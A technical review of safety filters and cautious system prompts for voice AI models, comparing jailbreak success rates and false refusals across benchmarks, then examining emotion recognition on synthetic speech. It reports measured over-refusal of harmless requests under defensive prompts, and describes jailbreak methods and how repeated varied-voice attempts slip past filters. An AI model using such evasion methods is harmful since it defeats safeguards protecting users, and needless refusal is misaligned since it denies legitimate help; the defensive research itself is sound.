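Peng and colleagues tested two output filters in JALMBench, Llama Guard 3 and Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that rated the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They also considered filtering the requests, but basic speech recognition could not accurately transcribe audio from some of the attacks, which changed its speed or pitch or added noise.

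Peng and colleagues also tried three system prompts telling the voice model to refuse harmful requests. They took these from research on models that process images, replacing words such as "image" with "audio". The table shows the average attack success rate across 12 models for plain harmful requests, and for those requests together with eight kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows accuracy on a spoken general-knowledge quiz. All figures are percentages.

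| Defence | Type | Plain requests | Plain requests and jailbreaks | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.5 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama Guard | Output filter | 0.4 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Azure | Output filter | 12.6 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| JailbreakBench | System prompt | 11.9 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| FigStep | System prompt | 9.2 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| AdaShield | System prompt | 9.4 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all the harmful answers to plain requests. With it, about one of the 246 requests succeeded with each model on average, compared with about 53 without a defence. Azure stopped fewer than half of the harmful answers, probably because its four categories leave out much of what the benchmark tests, such as misinformation and many illegal acts.

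Both filters did much worse against jailbreaks. Excluding plain requests, the average attack success rate was about 58% with no defence, 47% with Azure and 40% with Llama Guard. Some of these attacks try dozens or hundreds of versions of each request, so a filter that blocks most harmful replies can still let one through. In the three attacks for which Peng and colleagues counted attempts, Llama Guard more than doubled the average number needed to succeed.

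The output filters hardly changed quiz accuracy, but this is weak evidence about false refusals. The quiz consists of ordinary questions about the world, whose answers contain almost nothing that would trigger a safety classifier. A fairer test would use harmless questions about subjects such as medicines or computer security, where the right answer can look dangerous.

### The cost of cautious instructions

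AdaShield had the lowest average attack success rate of the five defences, but it reduced quiz accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Weaker models lost the most. DiVA's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio's from 44.2% to 25.3%. GPT-4o-Audio lost less than five points and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 1.3. Gemini's average attack success rate still fell from 61.7% to 20.7%. Capable models seem better able to follow a safety instruction without refusing or mishandling ordinary questions.

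Unlike a transcript filter, a system prompt relies on the voice model's own judgement, which the caller's delivery can influence. Prompts can still help against attacks that vary the delivery. When Feng and colleagues gave ten open models a cautious system prompt, the success rate of their attack, which uses many synthetic versions of each request, fell from 45.8% to 9.8%, but the models also refused nearly half of harmless requests.

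### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript omits tone of voice, most clues to who is speaking and any sounds other than speech. Some harm depends on this information. A classifier that receives only the words cannot tell a joke from a threat if the difference lies in tone, or recognize that the caller sounds like a young child. *AudioGuard* (2026), which tested safety filters on several collections of audio, found that harmful sounds other than speech remain a major blind spot for filters that rely on transcripts.

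Commercial moderation may have the same limits, as OpenAI's transcript-based checks for GPT-4o did. JALMBench used Azure only on the text of replies, so its results do not show how well any Microsoft product handles sound. A company buying speech moderation should ask whether the service analyses the audio as well as the words and, if so, whether the vendor has tested it on both human and synthetic voices.

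## Filters that listen to the sound

A sound-based filter can use information that a transcript leaves out, and it can be faster because it doesn't wait for one, but the speaker's voice can also affect the result. Some developers have trained these filters on synthetic speech and others on recordings of people. There is very little evidence on how well a filter trained on one works on the other.

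### An encoder, a classifier and a threshold

VoiceShield, the guard that Feng and colleagues placed in front of ten open models, has the usual design in a simple form. Its developers, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, started from the encoder of a small version of Whisper, which turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors. VoiceShield averages these vectors and passes the result to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the recording is malicious:

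$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad p = f(h), \qquad \text{block if } p \ge \tau$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoder's vector for moment $t$, $T$ is the number of vectors, $f$ is the small network and $\tau$ is the threshold. Ranjan and colleagues trained $f$ and left the encoder unchanged. The filter decides in about a tenth of a second on a mid-range graphics processor. Averaging the vectors keeps the filter small, but a short harmful passage in a long recording then has little influence on the result.

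Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. On a test set of 300 malicious and 647 harmless clips, the filter missed about five malicious clips and flagged three harmless ones at a threshold of 0.10. At 0.70, it missed about 17 malicious clips and flagged no harmless ones.

Developers usually take the filter's encoder from someone else, who trained it on a large collection of speech, and train the classifier on a much smaller set with safety labels. If the encoder's output differs between human and synthetic voices, as Ge and colleagues found for Emotion2vec, the classifier can learn that difference. If every harmful training example were synthetic and every harmless one were a recording of a person, the classifier could score well just by detecting synthesis. It would then block harmless requests made in a synthetic voice, such as a question about the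 weather.

VoiceShield and the next two filters avoid this problem by using the same kind of voice for harmful and harmless examples. But training on only one kind of voice doesn't teach a classifier to ignore the difference between the two kinds, so its behaviour on the other kind is hard to predict.

### Filters trained on synthetic speech

Labelled recordings of harmful speech are scarce, partly because people are reluctant to make them. Developers can instead use text-to-speech to synthesize text prompts that already have safety labels, and keep those labels for the audio.

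Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this with 2,800 English prompts and Kokoro, a small open text-to-speech model. Their filter has no encoder of its own. It uses the activations inside the voice model that is about to answer, in this case LLaMA-Omni, so it adds almost no delay. To choose a layer, they compared recordings with their transcripts:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i, t_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(a_i, t_j)$$

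Here $a_i$ is a layer's activations for recording $i$, $t_i$ is the same layer's activations for the transcript of that recording, and $\cos$ is a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The score is high when a recording's activations resemble those of its own transcript much more than those of other transcripts. It peaked at layer 21 of 32.

This choice of layer gives some reason to expect OMNIGUARD to work on human voices. If speech and text have similar representations at layer 21, that layer should mostly encode the meaning of the words and little of the voice. But a high score requires only that matched pairs be more similar than mismatched ones, so the layer could still encode much of the voice. Verma and colleagues did not compare human and synthetic readings of the same prompt.

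OMNIGUARD's accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 98.9% on nine collections of spoken prompts, with an average of 93.1%. These figures make it look better than it is, partly because Kokoro, the synthesizer used in its training, also produced the speech for at least five of the nine collections. Most of the collections also contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The lowest score came from a collection of online comments that includes harmless ones.

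The 82.0% on that mixed collection also suggests that LLaMA-Omni still distinguishes harmful from harmless speech at layer 21, at least for toxic language. However, the two formed a single cluster in JALMBench's plots of the final layer.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used synthetic speech on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Gemma 3n, an open Google model that accepts audio, to label inputs for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). They generated about 48,000 audio clips with CosyVoice 2.0, a text-to-speech system that imitated about 200 volunteers from a public speech collection in varied accents, emotions, speeds and speaking styles. They added background noise to some clips.

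The table compares Protect's F1 scores for violations in text and in synthetic speech. The F1 score combines the share of violations that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum here is 100. The last column shows Gemma 3n's score for speech before the extra training.

| Category | Text | Synthetic speech | Synthetic speech, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
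| Toxicity | 82.7 | 76.7 | 58.9 |
| Sexism | 92.7 | 91.8 | 85.4 |
| Privacy | 69.3 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Prompt injection | 96.6 | 95.0 | 86.1 |

Training filters on synthetic speech clearly improved their performance on other synthetic speech. The filters still performed worse on speech than on text. The gap was largest for privacy, perhaps because names, numbers and addresses are harder to make out when spoken.

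Avinash and colleagues argue for judging the audio directly because a transcript loses tone and emotion. But they copied each clip's label from the text, so tone did not affect the label. A harmless sentence spoken angrily, for example, still counted as harmless. Training on these labels teaches a filter to ignore delivery, which helps against an attacker who varies the tone of a harmful request. Avinash and colleagues give a similar reason for varying the voices, but this training cannot teach the filter to recognize harm that comes from the tone itself.

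The 200 reference speakers are real people, but every audio clip used to train or test the filter is synthetic. Neither OMNIGUARD nor Protect has therefore been tested on human callers. If the filters do worse on human voices, this will mostly affect ordinary users.

### Filters trained on recordings of people

Roblox, a gaming platform with voice chat, built the largest known filter trained on human speech. Its *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains how the company built the first version with almost no labelled recordings. Software cut real voice chat into clips, transcribed them, and ran Roblox's existing text filter on the transcripts. The company then trained a model to predict the text filter's output directly from the sound, because transcribing every conversation would have been too slow and expensive. Human moderators labelled only the evaluation data.

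The first version was trained on human voices, but its labels came from transcripts. A label could be wrong if the speech recogniser had misheard the player, and a threat that depended on tone would usually have been labelled harmless.

Later versions added human labels. According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages and Sharper Detection* (2026), the third version was trained on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people. It catches 61% of violations at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless speech. If one clip in a hundred broke the rules, about 38% of the clips it flagged would be violations.

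ROOST, an organization that distributes open safety tools, lists the classifier's eight categories, which include harassment, profanity, sexual content and disruptive noise. These are mostly offences between players. A calm request for help committing fraud might not trigger any of them, so this classifier could not simply replace a filter that screens requests to a voice model. Roblox gives no separate results for synthetic speech.

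Meta's classifier MuTox was also trained on recorded speech. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had people label short clips as toxic or not, with 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The clips came from volunteers' recordings and from speech on the web. The researchers trained a small classifier on speech and text encoded by SONAR, which maps both into a shared space.

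MuTox performed about as well as a leading text classifier working from transcripts, in the seven languages that classifier covers. Its scores seem to depend mostly on the words. When the researchers gave MuTox transcripts instead of sound, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. With training data in all 30 languages, the transcript version did better on average. This is partly because the researchers used text classifiers to find clips likely to be toxic, so clips that were toxic only in tone would rarely have been included. The tests used recordings from the same sources as the training data, so they don't show how MuTox would handle a synthetic voice.

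VoiceShield's training data are much smaller and cleaner. Voice actors recorded 6,310 English clips in a studio. About a third are malicious, which Ranjan and colleagues define as attempting to override a system's instructions, impersonate an administrator, obtain passwords or otherwise bypass the system's security. The rest are ordinary requests, such as setting a timer. On held-out clips from the same collection, the filter caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless ones. The false alarm was a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once.

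The good results partly reflect an easy test, because requests for passwords and requests for timers have few words in common. Ranjan and colleagues warn that they have not measured how background noise or telephone audio affects the filter. They also list traces of speech synthesis among the clues that a transcript loses, but all their training clips came from actors, so the classifier had no synthetic speech from which to learn those traces.

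### A filter trained on people meets synthetic speech

In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues tested this filter on synthetic voices. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard text collection, and synthesized them with Qwen3-TTS. They tested the ten models with no defence, with VoiceShield, and with the cautious system prompt (the "defensive prompt"). The table shows average attack success rates in percent, with false refusal rates in the last row.

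| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Spoken jailbreak text | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play story | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 versions with edited sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 versions with different voices, deliveries and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Average | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
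| False refusals | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield did best against spoken jailbreak text, cutting the attack success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%. The recordings contain open instructions to disregard the model's rules, as do many of the malicious clips in VoiceShield's training data. The training voices were human and the voice in these attacks was synthetic, so the result is the best available sign that a filter trained on human speech can work on synthetic speech when the wording is similar to its training data.

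Length alone does not seem to explain which recordings VoiceShield blocked. The spoken jailbreaks lasted 23 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for plain requests. But VoiceShield stopped very few of the recordings that hid a request among harmless tasks, and those lasted 26 seconds. It may have missed them partly because of its averaging, since the harmful request was only a small part of each recording.

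VoiceShield did far worse on plain requests than in its own test, according to a rough estimate from Feng and colleagues' timing data. With VoiceShield in place, all ten models refused 87 of the 200 plain requests, and VoiceShield had blocked 46% of those, or about 40. Some of the 40 were harmless. Voxtral Small refused one harmless request without the filter and 14 with it, and two other models that rarely refused harmless requests each refused 17 more with it. If the filter blocked 13 to 17 harmless requests, it blocked 23 to 27 harmful ones. It therefore blocked about a quarter of the harmful requests and about 15% of the harmless ones, compared with 98% and 0.15% in its own test.

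The synthetic voice may have contributed to this drop, but the words are a more likely cause. Most of JailbreakBench's harmful requests are for dangerous or abusive content and do not attack the voice system, so they fall outside what VoiceShield was trained to classify as malicious. Its harmless requests were written to touch on sensitive topics, unlike questions about the weather. Feng and colleagues had no human recordings of the 200 requests, so they could not determine how much of the drop came from the voice.

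The defensive prompt raised false refusals much more in some models than in others. In Fun-Audio-Chat, the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 17.7% to 4.3% and raised false refusals from 14% to 26%. In the larger of two MOSS-Audio models, false refusals rose from 12% to 59%. For requests hidden among harmless tasks, the prompt increased Voxtral Small's rate of harmful answers from 39% to 50%.

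### Twenty attempts in ten languages

VoiceShield hardly affected the attack that varied the voice, which succeeded 45.8% of the time without the filter and 44.1% with it. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filters are brittle when attackers search over different ways of speaking. They may be right, but repeated attempts alone could produce the same result even if the filter worked equally well on every voice.

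Suppose that $k$ of the 20 versions of a request would succeed without a filter, and that the filter catches each one independently with probability $c$. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - c^k$$

VoiceShield seems to have caught a quarter of harmful recordings when the requests were plain. If an attacker tries three versions of a request and needs only one to get through, a filter with that catch rate would let the attack through 98% of the time. A filter that catches 90% would still let it through 27% of the time. Repetition should help the attacker less than these figures suggest, because they treat the filter's verdicts as independent, and verdicts on the same words are not.

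The attack with edited sound helps separate these effects. It also used 20 versions of each request, but all were edits of one synthetic English recording, such as added noise, echo or a different pitch. VoiceShield reduced the attack's success rate by about 15% (from 22.3% to 18.9%), compared with 38% for single plain requests (from 7.1% to 4.4%). Repetition therefore probably weakens the filter even without a change of speaker, although the edits may also have contributed.

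When the voices varied, the reduction was only about 4%. But only 283 of this attack's 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were in nine other languages. VoiceShield was trained only on English, and Ranjan and colleagues say it will not work reliably in other languages. The models' own refusals may also have been weaker in some of those languages. The 44.1% figure is therefore poor evidence that an emotional or accented English voice gets past the filter.

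The small reduction is also close to the noise in the measurements. For three of the ten models, this attack succeeded one or two percentage points more often with VoiceShield than without it. VoiceShield can only block requests, so these increases must come from small variations in the models' answers or in the judging.

Feng and colleagues report only whether any of the attempts succeeded. A cleaner test would try each request once per delivery, using the same English words, as PJ-Break did for a model's own refusals, and record how often the filter blocks each delivery.

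An attacker needs little time to make 20 attempts. Producing the voices and running a model on all of them took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for a single plain request. VoiceShield classifies each recording separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Limiting how often a user can retry after a refusal might prevent more of these attacks than a somewhat better classifier would.

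### AudioGuard's separate paths for sound and words

AudioGuard, which researchers at the University of Illinois published in April 2026, uses two classifiers. One, called SoundGuard, checks the audio for a child's voice, the voice of any of more than 6,000 public figures, and harmful noises such as gunfire or screams. The other labels a Whisper transcript as "safe" or as one of 15 categories of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The two can run at the same time.

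A set of rules then combines their scores. If $s_k$ is the score for sound cue $k$ and $c_\ell$ is the score for content category $\ell$, then

$$\text{rule } r \text{ applies if } s_k \ge \tau_k \text{ for all } k \in S_r \text{ and } c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell \text{ for all } \ell \in C_r$$

Here $S_r$ and $C_r$ are the sound cues and content categories that the rule uses, and each $\tau$ is a threshold. One rule might block sexual content in a child's voice, and another might send misinformation in a politician's voice to a human reviewer. A company can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

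With this design, a synthetic voice matters less for ordinary harmful requests. When an adult who is not famous asks for help with a crime, AudioGuard's decision depends on the words, as a transcript filter's would, unless SoundGuard misclassifies the speaker as a child or a public figure.

The researchers prepared the text classifier for transcription errors by converting training text to synthetic speech and transcribing it back into text. *AudioGuard* reports that this raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of synthetic speech and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another. The benefit may be smaller for human callers, because speech recognisers make different mistakes on human and synthetic speech.

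The researchers also built a test collection, AudioSafetyBench, with 13,535 English examples and translations of some of them into 16 other languages. Its speech is synthetic and includes cloned celebrity voices and children's voices. They kept unsafe examples only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag them. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that results on it do not measure how often transcript filters fail in normal use.

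The table compares AudioGuard with two commercial models, Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, which the researchers prompted to act as filters. In the joint score, a verdict is correct only if the filter judges both the sound and the words correctly. All figures are percentages. The ElevenLabs set contains attacks made with that company's voice generator.

| Test set | AudioGuard, joint | AudioGuard, sound only | AudioGuard, words only | Gemini 3, joint | GPT-Audio, joint |
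|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6 | 87.5 | – | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs | 89.0 | 79.0 | 95.9 | 73.2 | 40.0 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 91.3 | – | 86.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.3 | – | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.9 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 74.3 | – | 84.9 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| AdvWave | 95.3 | – | 100.0 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
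| Average | 87.1 | – | – | 74.0 | 67.2 |

AudioGuard's largest lead is on AudioSafetyBench's speech, and almost all of it comes from identifying the speaker. Gemini 3 scored 93.4% on the words alone, and AudioGuard scored 93.6%. The test required the commercial models to name the celebrity, so a model that declines to identify people from their voices would fail however well it judged the words. On the four test sets from other researchers, AudioGuard led the better of the two commercial models by 1.3 to 6.3 points.

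Some of the scores also contradict the definition of the joint score. If a joint verdict is correct only when both parts are correct, the joint score cannot be higher than the score for either part. But on the ElevenLabs set, AudioGuard has a joint score of 89.0% and a sound-only score of 79.0%. On non-speech sounds, the joint score is 87.6% and the sound-only score is 87.5%. Rounding could explain that difference, but the paper's text gives the sound-only score as 81.5%. On Nemotron-Audio, the joint score is five points higher than the score for words.

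The competitors' scores have the same problem. On non-speech sounds, Gemini 3 has a joint score of 74.9% and a sound-only score of 57.3%, although the two should be identical for clips without words. The researchers may have run the tests under different conditions or scored them differently. Until they explain the discrepancy, the exact size of AudioGuard's lead is uncertain.

### No test with the same words in both voices

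These seven evaluations cover six filters, and none of them compares human and synthetic versions of the same harmful words.

| Filter | Voices in training | Voices in tests |
|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | Synthetic | Mostly synthetic |
| Protect | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Roblox's classifier | Players in voice chat | Players in voice chat |
| MuTox | Recorded speech, plus text | Recorded speech |
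| VoiceShield | Voice actors | Voice actors; synthetic in the ten-model comparison |
| AudioGuard | Synthetic for the words; an encoder trained on celebrity recordings for the speaker | Mostly synthetic |

VoiceShield is the only filter with results for both human and synthetic voices. It missed about 2% of plain harmful requests in the human-voice test and about 75% in the synthetic-voice test. Because the two tests used entirely different words, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase the synthetic voice caused.

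The missing experiment would be fairly easy. Peng and colleagues already have their JALMBench requests in both human and synthetic voices, and could run any of the open filters on them. They would also need harmless requests in both kinds of voice to measure false refusals.

Such a test should report the filter's scores as well as its verdicts. A filter might rank harmful requests above harmless ones equally well in both kinds of voice, but give every synthetic recording a slightly higher score. With a single threshold, it would wrongly block more harmless requests in synthetic voices. A developer could correct this by adjusting the threshold for synthetic voices. If the filter instead failed to separate harmful from harmless requests in the unfamiliar kind of voice, no threshold would help, and it would need new training data.

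## Emotion recognition on synthetic speech

Without a matched-text test of safety filters, the nearest comparison between human and synthetic voices comes from emotion recognition, in which a classifier labels a voice as angry, sad and so on. In March 2026, Ge and colleagues reported that a classifier trained on human recordings scored 99.6% on one collection of human speech and 15.3% on a synthetic version of it. A classifier trained on synthetic speech did just as badly on the human recordings.

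They conclude that current emotion classifiers cannot generalise to synthetic speech. Their results show a severe failure in one kind of classifier, but their figures for other models don't support so broad a claim.

Speech developers use emotion classifiers to evaluate their products. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), for example, compares text-to-speech systems by how often a version of Emotion2vec recognises the intended emotion in their output. Such comparisons are of little use if the classifier misidentifies emotions in synthetic speech.

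### Human recordings and their synthetic versions

Most of the experiments use Emotion2vec, which Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *emotion2vec*. They trained it on 262 hours of human speech from five English collections, without emotion labels. One copy of the network received recordings with parts masked out and learned to match the output of another copy that received the whole recording. Developers then train a small classifier on the network's output, using recordings labeled with emotions.

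Ge and colleagues took their human speech from existing collections of acted emotion. In TESS, two actresses read the same short sentences in seven emotions. In CREMA-D, 91 actors also repeat the same sentences in different emotions. IEMOCAP contains conversations between pairs of actors, so the words often give a clue to the emotion.

To make the synthetic versions, the researchers transcribed the human recordings with software and had a synthesizer speak the transcripts with a chosen emotion. They picked the open systems that expressed emotion most clearly: two text-to-speech systems, CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2, and two speech-to-speech models, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice.

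Even these systems often failed to convey the intended emotion, so four graduate students from the research group listened to every clip and discarded those in which the emotion was not clear and strong. They knew the intended emotion and answered only yes or no, which is easier than naming an emotion without a hint, so some clips that passed may still have been ambiguous. The paper does not report how often the four agreed.

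### Failure in both directions

In the main experiment, Ge and colleagues trained one Emotion2vec classifier on human speech and another on synthetic speech, then tested each on both kinds. The table shows their accuracy in percent. RAVDESS, another acted collection, has no synthetic test set because it repeats a few sentences so often that the researchers needed all its synthetic clips for training.

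| Test speech | Trained on human speech | Trained on synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human, IEMOCAP | 71.3 | 55.7 |
| Human, RAVDESS | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Human, TESS | 99.6 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic, IEMOCAP | 49.6 | 89.2 |
| Synthetic, TESS | 15.3 | 91.8 |

Random guessing among the seven emotions in TESS would score about 14%, and both classifiers scored close to that on the kind of speech they were not trained on. The percentages imply that the human-trained classifier got 30 of 196 synthetic clips right: 18 angry, 11 fearful and one surprised. It missed every happy, sad, disgusted and neutral clip. The synthetic-trained classifier recognised all 40 neutral human clips but only two of the other 240.

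Accuracy fell less on IEMOCAP, and the change varied by emotion. It dropped from 76% to 25% on sad speech but rose from 64% to 80% on happy speech. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because about half of the synthetic IEMOCAP clips were neutral, so a classifier that labelled every clip neutral would have scored 51%. With the four emotions weighted equally, the accuracy of the classifier trained on human speech fell from 72% to 53%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

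Commercial synthesizers reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the size of the failure depended heavily on which system produced the speech. On speech made from the TESS sentences, Emotion2vec scored 46.4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS and 64.2% with the speech-to-speech model GPT-4o Audio. On the CREMA-D sentences, it scored 32.9% and 52.6%, respectively.

### Weak expression, scarce data and unfamiliar text

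Ge and colleagues argue that a lack of emotion in the synthetic voices doesn't fully explain the classifier's poor results, because it still did poorly after the four listeners had removed the unclear clips. They also found no strong link between how often people heard a clear emotion in a synthesizer's output and how often Emotion2vec recognised it.

Weak expression still seems to explain a substantial part of the gap. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to identify which of four emotions a voice expressed. The listeners were right for 70.8% of real recordings, 62.0% of F5-TTS clips, 58.1% of CosyVoice 2 clips and 39.4% of StyleTTS 2 clips. A classifier based on Emotion2vec and trained on human speech scored between 47% and 53% on the CosyVoice 2 clips, not far below the listeners,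 and between 47% and 50% on the StyleTTS 2 clips, better than the listeners.

Human judgements are also an uncertain standard. For *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues had people with psychology degrees rate 12,600 synthetic clips for 40 emotions. Their ratings had a consistency of only 0.14, where 1 is perfect. Ge and colleagues used seven broad emotions, which are easier to tell apart, but no synthetic clip has a correct emotion label in the way a transcript has correct words.

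Scarce training data is a weaker explanation. Earlier work had found that Emotion2vec struggled with disgust, fear and surprise because it had few examples of them, and its errors on speech from one text-to-speech system fitted this pattern. But with IndexTTS 2 and the speech-to-speech models, accuracy fell for nearly every emotion, including anger, happiness and sadness, which had plenty of examples. On synthetic TESS, the classifier trained on human speech recognised fear better than any other emotion.

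The text might also have caused the classifier's errors. In an early test, Ge and colleagues synthesized 3,028 sentences written by GPT-4o, which may have differed from the sentences in Emotion2vec's training data. They ruled this out by synthesizing the transcripts of TESS. The classifier still failed, although the words were the same as in the human recordings, apart from any transcription errors.

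The remaining explanation is the sound. Training a model on human speech and testing it on synthetic speech, and vice versa, confirms that the two differ acoustically, but the difference could come from traces left by the software or from how a synthesizer renders emotion.

### Which stage of synthesis causes the drop

To find where the difference arises, Ge and colleagues rebuilt the TESS recordings with CosyVoice 2, replacing more and more of each recording with synthetic output. CosyVoice 2 has the usual three stages (tokens, spectrogram and waveform). The table gives Emotion2vec's accuracy when CosyVoice 2 also received the original recording as its example of the voice.

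| Version of the recording | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original human speech | 83.9 |
| Sound rebuilt from the real spectrogram | 82.4 |
| Spectrogram and sound rebuilt from the real speech tokens | 84.1 |
| Everything generated from the text, with predicted tokens | 34.6 |
| The same, after removing clips with unclear emotion | About 50 |

The starting point is 83.9% and not 99.6%, probably because this test used a version of Emotion2vec without extra training on TESS.

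Predicting the tokens caused almost the entire drop. When the tokens came from the actress's own recording, the classifier recognised the emotion as well as in the original, although software had generated all of the sound. With other examples of the voice, such as half of the recording or a different speaker, accuracy on speech generated from text fell further, to around 30% on average. The last two stages still added little error. IndexTTS 2 showed the same pattern.

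Ge and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch introduced by token prediction. But real tokens also preserve the actress's rhythm and intonation, while predicted tokens contain the system's own attempt at an angry or sad reading. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a technical flaw in the tokens from that of a different performance of the emotion. It does show that a synthetic waveform need not by itself cause an emotion classifier to make errors.

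Removing unclear clips raised accuracy from 34.6% to about 50%, which suggests that weak expression accounts for nearly a third of the 49-point drop. The rest could come from emotions expressed in unusual ways that people recognise but the classifier does not.

### Linear probes and what they can show

Ge and colleagues next examined what information Emotion2vec's output contains. They used linear probes, as the AEGIS study did, training only a set of weights on the unchanged network's output:

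$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left(w_k \cdot h + b_k\right)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that the network produces for a recording, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned weights for category $k$. The probe computes one weighted sum for each category and picks the highest. Because it can do nothing more complicated, high accuracy means the information is easy to read from the network's output.

One probe distinguished human from synthetic speech with 99.8% accuracy, another identified the synthesizer with 75.0% accuracy, and a third identified the emotion with 59.9% accuracy. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would be right half the time for human or synthetic speech but only about one time in six or seven for emotion. The network's output therefore does contain emotional information, although the source of the speech is much easier to identify.

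Ge and colleagues infer that differences between synthesizers probably distract a classifier built on this output. The probes alone can't establish this, because a classifier may ignore information that a probe can find. The rebuilt recordings are some evidence against the inference, since the classifier performed as well on them as on the originals, even though they presumably carried the vocoder's traces too.

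A probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, so researchers add controls. In their study of voice models, Peng and Nuchged compared each probe with one trained on the same kind of encoder with random weights, which showed how much of the accuracy came from the encoder's training. In another test, they shuffled the labels and confirmed that the probe then found almost nothing.

Other information, such as wording, can also outweigh emotion when all the speech is human. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether Emotion2vec places recordings of the same emotion close together. Each test compared a reference recording with two others, only one of which had the same emotion. On CREMA-D, when all three recordings had the same speaker and words, the one with the matching emotion was closer to the reference 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the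 recording with the wrong emotion shared the reference's words, the one with the matching emotion was closer just 3.4% of the time.

### Training a classifier to ignore the source

If traces of the synthesizer mislead the classifier, removing them should help. Ge and colleagues tried this with domain-adversarial training, a method that trains two classifiers with opposing effects. A small network $F$ processes Emotion2vec's output $x$. One classifier, $C$, uses the result to predict the emotion, while another, $D$, uses it to predict the source of the speech. In its standard form, the training goal is

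$$\min_{F,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{emotion}}\big(C(F(x))\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{source}}\big(D(F(x))\big)$$

Each $L$ measures a classifier's errors, and $\lambda$ sets how much the source matters. $D$ learns to identify the source, while $F$ learns to keep information that helps $C$ and remove information that helps $D$. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the correction that $D$ sends back to $F$, so $F$ changes in ways that hinder $D$ instead of helping it.

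The researchers trained all the classifiers on a mixture of human and synthetic speech, which included human recordings from CREMA-D but no synthetic versions of them. They then tested the classifiers on synthetic CREMA-D, once with the two synthesizers from the training data (CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio) and once with four new ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Familiar synthesizers | New synthesizers |
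|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial, hiding whether speech is synthetic | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| Adversarial, hiding the vocoder | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Adversarial, hiding the synthesizer | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary training of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 68.9 | 57.1 |

Ge and colleagues' claim that adversarial training does not improve generalisation is right for new synthesizers but wrong for familiar ones. On new synthesizers, the best version gained less than one percentage point and the others did worse. On familiar synthesizers, all three versions in the table improved, as did three more that balanced the two kinds of speech within each training batch. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 296 clips, so the best version classified 55 more of them correctly.

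The ordinary classifier did worse on speech from synthesizers it had trained on than on speech from new ones. It may have learned patterns that linked CosyVoice 2 or Kimi-Audio to particular emotions in the training sentences, which would have misled it on other sentences. If so, adversarial training would have helped by hiding those patterns. The two test sets may also differ in difficulty.

The method lowered accuracy on human speech in CREMA-D from 78.4% to between 71% and 73%. Training the larger Qwen2.5-Omni worked better on every test set. It reached 82.2% on human speech in CREMA-D, but its accuracy was still 13 points lower on speech from familiar synthesizers and 25 points lower on speech from new ones.

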